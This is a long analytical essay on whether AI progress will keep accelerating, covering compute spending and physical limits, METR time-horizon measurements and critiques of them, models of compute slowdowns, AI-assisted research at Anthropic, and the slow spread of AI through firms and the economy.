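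Even so, two weeks after the November fall, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called *the biggest IPO ever*. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter. With no other income, $81 billion would cover about two years at that rate, or about one year if spending kept growing fourfold annually. Investors were still willing to fund the leading companies' next increase in compute, but each increase needs several times as much money as the last.

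Demand gives lenders some reason for confidence. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Rental prices for four-year-old H100s had been falling, but Second Thoughts reports that they began to soar in 2026. Even full data centres may not be profitable, though, if developers are selling tokens at a loss to win customers.

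Companies may also slow down by choice. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model by six weeks in late 2026. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve later ones. If compute grows fivefold a year, a six-week delay sets it back by only about 17 percent, so pauses of this length would matter more for safety work than for the long-run trend.

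### Checking a forecast from 2024

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI examined four possible obstacles: power, chip manufacturing, data, and a "latency wall". The latency wall arises because training steps must happen in order, and each takes a minimum time for signals to pass through the model and between chips. Power and chip manufacturing were the tightest limits.

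Training compute has grown as forecast so far. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost exactly what fourfold annual growth would give. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest training run has to grow only threefold a year from Grok 4, so the forecast could still hold if growth slowed moderately.

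Construction is also roughly on schedule. Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By 2026 the largest known site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, had about 1.1 gigawatts, the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, and capital costs of $35 billion. At 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, it could perform

7 × 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

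If training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4, a training run would use nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2026. A company could reach that figure at New Carlisle by training for longer or by using less precise arithmetic, but developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to know whether anyone has.

Even if it lasted nine months and used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or about 15 times the capacity of New Carlisle. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a 15-fold increase takes a little over two years, so the forecast still looks achievable. But the forecast covered only technical feasibility, and Epoch AI left open whether any company would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars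 required.

### How far chips are from physical limits

Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived this limit in 1961. It is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

Nvidia's B200 chip draws 1,200 watts and performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so each operation uses about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That would be enough to erase some 170 million bits at the Landauer limit. An ordinary arithmetic circuit discards tens or hundreds of bits per operation, so the real gap is probably closer to a factor of a million. (In principle a reversible computer, which never erases anything, could go below the limit, but nobody has built a practical one.)

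Engineers can't close most of that gap with existing technology. To switch reliably, a transistor needs far more than the minimum energy, and a chip spends much of its power charging wires and moving data. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the standard type of chip could become about 200 times more efficient than it was then, with a wide margin of error. At 34 percent a year, that improvement would take 18 years.

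Physical limits on efficiency are therefore unlikely to stop growth by 2030, but they rule out fifteen more years of growth at the past rate of 4.5-fold a year, which would multiply compute by about six billion. Even if chips became 200 times more efficient, expanding all AI computing that much from a starting point of 20 gigawatts would take more than three times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

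### Dettmers and Fu on the next few years

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks hardware gains will run out much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), he argues that people who extrapolate compute forget that computation is physical. Moving data takes more energy and time as memories get larger and further from the processor, and shrinking transistors does little to help. In his view, graphics chips stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018, and the gains since then came from one-off features such as specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, high-bandwidth memory and less precise numbers. He expected the remaining gains, from better ways of linking chips within a rack, to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought scaling could continue for only one or two more years.

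His argument about precision is strong. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and chipmakers have gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four, so at most one or two halvings are left.

But the claim that chips stopped improving in 2018 is hard to reconcile with prices. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, costs $12,000 and has about a third of an H100's computing power, so it costs $38,000 per H100 equivalent. The H100 costs $25,000. The B200, which Nvidia began to ship in late 2024, costs $37,000 and has 2.5 times the power of an H100, or about $15,000 per equivalent. These comparisons keep precision fixed at 8 bits, so the improvement doesn't come from using lower-precision numbers. Performance per dollar rose about 24 percent a year, well short of the 49 percent that Epoch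 AI now reports but well above zero. Dettmers could still reply that better packaging and memory produced much of this gain, and that engineers can't repeat it.

Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* that developers were far from fully using the hardware they already had. Recent training runs used only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed, while some older runs had reached about half. The best models of late 2025 had also been trained on older chips and smaller clusters than companies were then installing, so their abilities did not yet reflect the newer hardware.

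DeepSeek trained its V3 model at about 17 percent of its chips' peak speed. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.7 million chip-hours, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, while the chips could do about 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit precision. Developers also adopt new number formats slowly. Epoch AI found that widespread adoption took three to four years in past cycles, so much of the gain from 4-bit hardware may not have reached large training runs yet.

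Fu has the better argument about the next few years, and chip sales since he wrote are consistent with it. But the sources of growth he cites also run out. A company can go from using 20 percent of its chips' peak speed to using 50 percent only once, and clusters can keep getting larger only while companies have the money and electricity to build and run them. Dettmers may be several years early but still right that hardware will eventually contribute much less than it has.

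### What would remain after 2030

If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year for four more years, it will reach 410 times today's level, adding 2.6 orders of magnitude to the almost ten gained over the past 15 years. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 79 percent of the growth over those 19 years would already have happened, but today's training compute would be only 0.24 percent of the final level.

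*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, predicts that training compute will keep growing after 2027 to 2029, but three to four times more slowly. If this means dividing the exponent by three or four, fivefold annual growth becomes about 1.5-fold to 1.7-fold, roughly what better chips alone would provide if spending levelled off. By the post's estimate, an increase like that of the six years or so after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

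The case for a slowdown around 2030 rests on several limits. Longer training runs stop helping around 2027. Before 2030, the leading developers will have no more chips to take over from other companies, and at about the same time the AI industry will have no more factory capacity to take over from other industries. Spending can't grow much faster than the economy once it reaches several percent of output. Each date is uncertain by a few years, but companies would have to overcome all of these limits for fast growth to continue through the 2030s.

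They might do so if AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, which Epoch AI names as the condition for continued fourfold growth. Robots that build power stations and chip factories would ease several limits at once. Many forecasters therefore think much depends on the next few years, because growth will slow unless AI becomes capable enough to pay for its own expansion before the limits take hold.

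Suppose, as a hypothetical, that AI can speed up the economy in this way once training compute passes some threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next five orders of magnitude. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year for four more years, the chance of reaching the threshold in that time would be 52 percent, or 13 percentage points a year. If growth then slowed to 1.5-fold a year, each further year would add only about 3.5 points. Someone who expects the threshold to be far higher, or who doubts that more compute will produce this effect at all, has much less reason to treat the years before 2030 as decisive. Better methods would also bring the threshold closer while compute grew slowly, although researchers would have less new compute for testing them.

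## Whether more compute will keep producing more capable AI

Companies could keep adding chips into the 2030s and still gain little if extra compute stopped making AI more capable. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but loss is a poor guide to what the model can do. Many forecasters therefore use time horizons, which measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

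METR tests models on 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check each result automatically. METR also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and averages their successful times to get each task's length. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is 50 percent. METR also reports the shorter task length at which the chance is 80 percent.

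A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

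METR's measurements become less reliable as models improve, because it has few long tasks. By January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours measured with these tasks are unreliable. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but Planned Obsolescence gives the 95 percent confidence range as 5.3 to 66 hours.

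The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time.

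### Faster growth since 2024

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reportedly put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old seven-month doubling time.

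Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models made the easier increase between 2023 and early 2025.

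But the pace held afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours just under a year later, a doubling roughly every three months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was under five months.

### Tasks that need judgement

For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

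Developers' explanation is that reinforcement learning depends on quick, reliable checks, and it may take months to learn whether a model chose a good research direction. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics.

Models also fall short at ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

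These results mean that the ten-fold annual growth in time horizons describes one kind of work, and that forecasters shouldn't apply it to every kind. The results don't show that models have stopped improving at judgement, because a single round of tests can't reveal a trend.

### Naam's comparison with company data

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do even in research and programming. OpenAI and Google have published data on their models' performance on internal work. Naam compared this data with horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons at 80 percent success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

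By Naam's reconstruction, the best model available on 1 September 2026 had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. But these ratios compare different models, so the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are fairer.

Naam answers three objections from critics in an addendum: the capability index may be a poor basis for the conversion, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's lead can't explain the gaps for matched models, but impossible tasks might explain much of the gaps.

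Suppose a model's 80 percent horizon is normally a fifth of its 50 percent horizon, and that 15 percent of the internal tasks were impossible, perhaps because the instructions were wrong. To succeed 80 percent of the time overall, the model must now complete 94 percent of the remaining tasks, which means sixteen successes for every failure instead of four. On METR's curve, this cuts the 80 percent horizon to a fifth of its normal length, even though the model is just as capable. If more than 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, no model could have an 80 percent horizon.

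Familiarity with the work also affects how long a task takes. Like new employees, METR's test-takers know little about a task in advance. In METR's original study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. A task that METR would count as six hours might therefore take a company's own engineer between 20 minutes and an hour and a quarter. Together with the hypothetical 15 percent of impossible tasks, this could account for the whole gap even if both measurements are right.

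Naam is still right about the practical conclusion. Anyone who takes a 27-hour horizon to mean that an AI can do three days of an engineer's ordinary work will be badly misled, and METR warns against this reading on its page.

He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied, which is a more serious challenge to the trend. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every horizon by the same factor, so it can't explain slower growth. Staff may have given better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether test scores still track useful ability, but several more years of the same pattern would be strong evidence that they no longer do.

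### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. They start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = k × E^λ / A^β

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is training compute, and E is the compute spent on experiments.
- A is the efficiency of methods, so A × C is effective compute.
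- F is an unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.
- λ measures how much experiments help, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and k is a constant.

If experimental compute (E) grows steadily, the growth rate of methods (A) settles at λ/β times that of E, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, E^λ/A^β stays constant. If methods improve more slowly, the ratio rises and progress speeds up, while faster improvement lowers the ratio and slows progress down.

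Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute. If that compute grows at rate g, effective compute grows at (1 + λ/β) × g, and so

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1 percent of extra effective compute.

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant as well. This means g is multiplied by a constant, so if compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, horizons do too.

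This conclusion depends on the equations' assumption that only experimental compute improves methods. Under that assumption, a company with a million AI researchers and no additional chips would make no faster progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own methods at an accelerating rate on existing hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and present their forecast as conditional on the assumption.

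They also tested whether γ is constant. Within each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models of different sizes use nearly the same methods, so their differences come mostly from compute. On a logarithmic scale, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation in horizon within these families, and 95 percent after they corrected for models whose size and training text were out of balance. This is better evidence than two trends rising together, but it covers only two families and relies mostly on horizons inferred from other benchmarks.

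### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Suppose horizons double every seven months while compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold, about the recent rate for sales of new chips, the doubling time becomes

7 × ln 4.5 / ln 2.5 = 7 × 1.504 / 0.916 ≈ 11.5 months.

A 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach one working month, or about 167 hours. That would take two years at the old rate and a little over three at the new one.

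Whitfill and colleagues made a fuller forecast using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They predict that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. It is longer because AI reaches that rate later, so more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth slows.

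### Testing the model against 2026

The model's fixed ratio between horizon growth and compute growth has not held. In the data behind the model, OpenAI's horizons and research compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so tenfold annual growth in horizons should have required about tenfold annual growth in compute, but OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold in 2025.

The most likely explanation is reinforcement learning. Developers scaled it up from such a small base that at first it added little to their total compute. In the equations, this would appear as a jump in A that did not come from growth in E. Longer reasoning also helped, but it uses inference compute, which the model leaves out.

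The failure doesn't refute the claim that a compute slowdown would slow AI down, because compute growth hasn't yet slowed as the model describes, but it makes the size of the effect much less certain. If the newer relationship lasts, a 3.6-month doubling time at 4.5-fold compute growth would lengthen to 5.9 months at 2.5-fold, which is still faster than the old trend. If reinforcement learning gave a one-off boost, the doubling time could return to seven months and then lengthen towards 11.5, though companies would keep the ability they had already gained.

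### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

Progress might also have sped up because AI now does much of AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating this. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

METR's main conclusion, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate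 was 1.4.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. It also thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Eighty percent of the acceleration is much less than 80 percent of the progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's help added about 0.72 and other causes about 0.18, so AI's help would account for 38 percent of current progress (0.72/1.9). More than half would still come from whatever drove progress before, including steady growth in compute. The 0.18 could include faster growth in compute, but a company whose compute keeps growing fourfold every year gets no acceleration from that growth.

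Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that no bottleneck had yet appeared that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

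Anthropic's statements had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

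The public data are also consistent with compute playing a larger role. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. If the jump came from training a larger model, the compute theory would predict it. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't fully explain the data, and dprkay agrees that the growth rate changed too.

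A small experiment gives more direct evidence that better models speed up research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. They were randomly assigned help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, which makes the comparison fair. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. But the task was unusually well suited to AI because researchers could measure their progress by timing the program, and a company's overall research can't speed up as much if it spends most of its time waiting for experiments.

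### Whether AI researchers can do without more chips

How AI's help affects the compute theory depends largely on what would happen if compute stopped growing. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, methods would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes nearly the opposite assumption:

pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

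In Gan's baseline scenario, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of AI progress, and productivity also rises tenfold as AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This advance takes 18 months if compute doubles every six months. With the same equation and numbers but no growth in compute, it would take about 32 months, so AI would still advance rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. Gan chose these values as an illustration and did not measure them.

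Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version of their model that allows both possibilities. It gives labour a weight of α in research and experimental compute a weight of 1 − α. Suppose that AI systems do the labour, and that doubling the efficiency of methods, A, doubles the useful labour they supply. With compute fixed, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αλ − β). If αλ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, the growth rate falls toward zero.

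Their estimate that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year gives a rough idea of the threshold. If experimental compute grew 3.3-fold a year and the human research workforce grew 1.7-fold (an invented figure), α would have to exceed about 62 percent for progress to sustain itself without new chips, which means labour would have to matter considerably more than experiments. Nobody has measured α well, and its value may change as AI systems learn to get more from each experiment.

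Believers in the compute theory can reply that AI systems that do research also depend on compute. Training and running them both take chips, so a company with twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies. This is a fair defence of the claim that compute is necessary. It also supports the claim about winning methods, since AI-assisted research is a general method that improves with more compute.

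Compute becomes a less reliable predictor of results when AI systems do the research, because the same chips do far more research when they run a better model. An outsider who knows only how many operations a company performed would therefore make a worse forecast than before. It also becomes harder to say how much progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms. If an AI system uses compute to discover a better training method, one could credit the gain to either. The two views still differ on how far progress would slow if the supply of chips levelled off.

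### Whether new ideas are now the limit

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that scale has stopped being the main source of progress. He told Patel in November 2025 that AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and was now returning to an "age of research" with much bigger computers. He doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

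Sutskever's main evidence was that models generalise much worse than people. He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and has the better career. He compared models to the first student, which would explain why they can excel at tests while making baffling mistakes in ordinary work. He also pointed out that AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips and the first transformers on a few dozen at most. A laboratory may therefore not need the largest cluster to find the next important idea.

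Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to start his own company, goes further and thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the world works by predicting what will happen, using abstract descriptions instead of words or pixels. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of data through the eyes, roughly as much as the largest language models have taken from text. He argues that text alone can't supply what the child learns.

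Models now complete many software tasks that take people hours, writing far more than 10,000 tokens along the way. One of LeCun's older arguments implies that they should almost always fail at tasks this long. If a model has a small chance e of making a fatal mistake at each token, its chance of getting through n tokens is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, the model has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 tokens correctly and a 0.005 percent chance of completing 10,000. The formula fails because it treats every mistake as final, whereas a model can run its program, see that it doesn't work, and fix it.

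Amodei responds to the comparison with human learners by placing pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A model starts from random numbers, while a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution. On this view, it is unfair to compare the trillions of words a model trains on with the tens of millions a child hears in the first few years. It would be better to compare the child's learning with how quickly a trained model picks up something new from the material it is given. That weakens the argument from data, though it doesn't explain why models that do so well on tests still fall short of an employee.

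Believers also argue that the field has never had to choose between ideas and scale. Reasoning models were a new idea, and they arrived without a pause in progress. Small experiments often mislead, so a laboratory with few chips may struggle to recognise the idea it needs. Sutskever partly agrees, since the "age of research" he describes still relies on big computers.

Evidence from the year after his interview favored the believers' view over his. Time horizons kept growing at the faster rate, OpenAI's pretraining losses fell more quickly, and Anthropic's pace of progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled. The existing approach had not stalled by late 2026.

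But Sutskever's deeper claim was about generalisation, and the evidence on that favours scale less. The fastest gains came where a program can check the answer, as he would expect if models mainly master what they practise. The failed attempts to design evaluations matter most here, because deciding what to test is part of having a research idea. If AI systems can write the code and run the experiments but people still have to choose which experiments are worth running, the supply of good human ideas will limit how much research speeds up, however many copies of the AI a company can afford.

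## Whether most of the effects on work and the economy lie ahead

Even when a new technology works well, it usually takes years to change how people live and work. Electricity is the standard example. Economists call a technology's spread into everyday use diffusion, and Wang expects AI's effects to lag behind what the models can do because diffusion is slow.

### Forty years of electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies* says that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years afterwards. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay.

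A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft near the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand close to the shaft, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was working. The first factory owners to adopt electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, so they gained little.

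The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, build cheaper single-storey factories, and repair one machine without stopping the others. But the change required new buildings, engineers who knew how to design them, and managers willing to scrap equipment that still ran. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster.

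### Two reasons for saying "early"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI will spread in much the same way, with people and organisations setting the pace and the largest effects taking decades. They don't use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

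In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Language models are a method, and a code editor with AI built in is a product. Early adoption includes individuals making simple apps with such an editor. Better models directly speed up only the first step. Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption depends on how fast people change their habits and organisations find new business models.

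The essay also warns against judging how much AI is used by counting its users. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Wang that we are early in the AI transition, but for a different reason. Wang expects more compute to keep producing much better models, while Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the change would still lie ahead even if the models never improved again.

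It is hard to tell these views apart from present data, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the value AI could add if everyone used it fully grows at a continuous rate g, and that firms close the gap between this potential and what they have achieved at a rate of 1/τ a year. The share they have achieved then settles at

1 / (1 + gτ).

Firms have achieved about a quarter of the potential if it grows 10 percent a year and τ is 30 years, or if it triples every year and τ is 2.6 years. But if the models then stopped improving, closing half of the remaining gap would take 21 years in the slow case and less than two in the fast one. Both Wang and the Princeton authors would expect the effects so far to be small.

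### How deeply firms use AI

More than a billion people, or about one in eight, use AI, but that includes people who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question. Surveys of American businesses better show how widely AI is used at work. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Among those with at least 250 employees, 37 percent did. By late 2026 the overall share had reached 25 percent, 2.3 points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

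*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57 percent of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds of these firms used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives, also found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives perceived larger productivity gains than the researchers could measure.

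According to the working paper, 18 percent of businesses used AI around the end of 2025. If adoption follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the rise from 18 to 25 percent in about 11 months implies that half of businesses will use AI by about 2029 and 90 percent by about 2034. This is a rough estimate from two data points. It also counts any use of AI, which is like counting a factory in the 1890s as electrified because it had electric bulbs in its office.

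Breadth of use may be a better sign of how far firms have got with AI. In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions were more likely to have cut jobs. Employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no clear link with job cuts once the researchers accounted for breadth and investment. This fits the history of electric motors, where the large effects came from reorganising the factory. But the link between breadth and job cuts may also arise because firms that already want to cut costs are quicker to adopt AI.

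### The Remote Labor Index

AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test whether AI agents could do paid freelance work. They collected 240 projects completed by professionals in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Half the projects had taken a person more than about 11 hours. An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the original.

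The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This doesn't mean that AI has taken 41 percent of freelance work, because the index leaves out projects that require a conversation with the client, and a client can't know in advance which attempts will succeed. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project. Letting an AI try first costs $80, with $20 for the AI and $60 for someone to check the result. If the AI fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer.

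| AI success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with $600 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $665 | 11% more |
| 21% | $554 | 8% less |
| 41.3% | $432 | 28% less |

With these invented prices, trying the AI first saves money if it succeeds more than 13 percent of the time. Models could improve for years below that rate without affecting how many freelancers clients hire, then start to affect it within months once they pass it. So low use is weak evidence about the near future of work that models have only just become good enough to do.

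Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs, because they come with a written brief and a clear end. That may be one reason no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on its office work, even though some did well on the index.

### Output and productivity

So far, AI has affected American output mainly through the construction of data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of that went on imports, which don't add to American GDP, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. The rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

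Neither figure measures diffusion. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, whether or not anyone uses it afterwards. Furman deliberately left out productivity, where he thinks the signs of an effect are "debatable and not large".

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects on jobs and productivity. They attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI, and write that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us". Investors seem to agree. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, though data on output and jobs show little broad change.

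Productivity statistics may understate progress because firms often pay for a new technology before they benefit from it. In Feng (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article from the Chinese outlet Yicai, Furman says perhaps 10 percent of firms already see large gains from AI. Most have not applied it at scale, and others are less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use it. He thinks firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, so he expects gains even if the models stop improving.

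### Layoffs attributed to AI

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off roughly 1.6 million people a month for all reasons.

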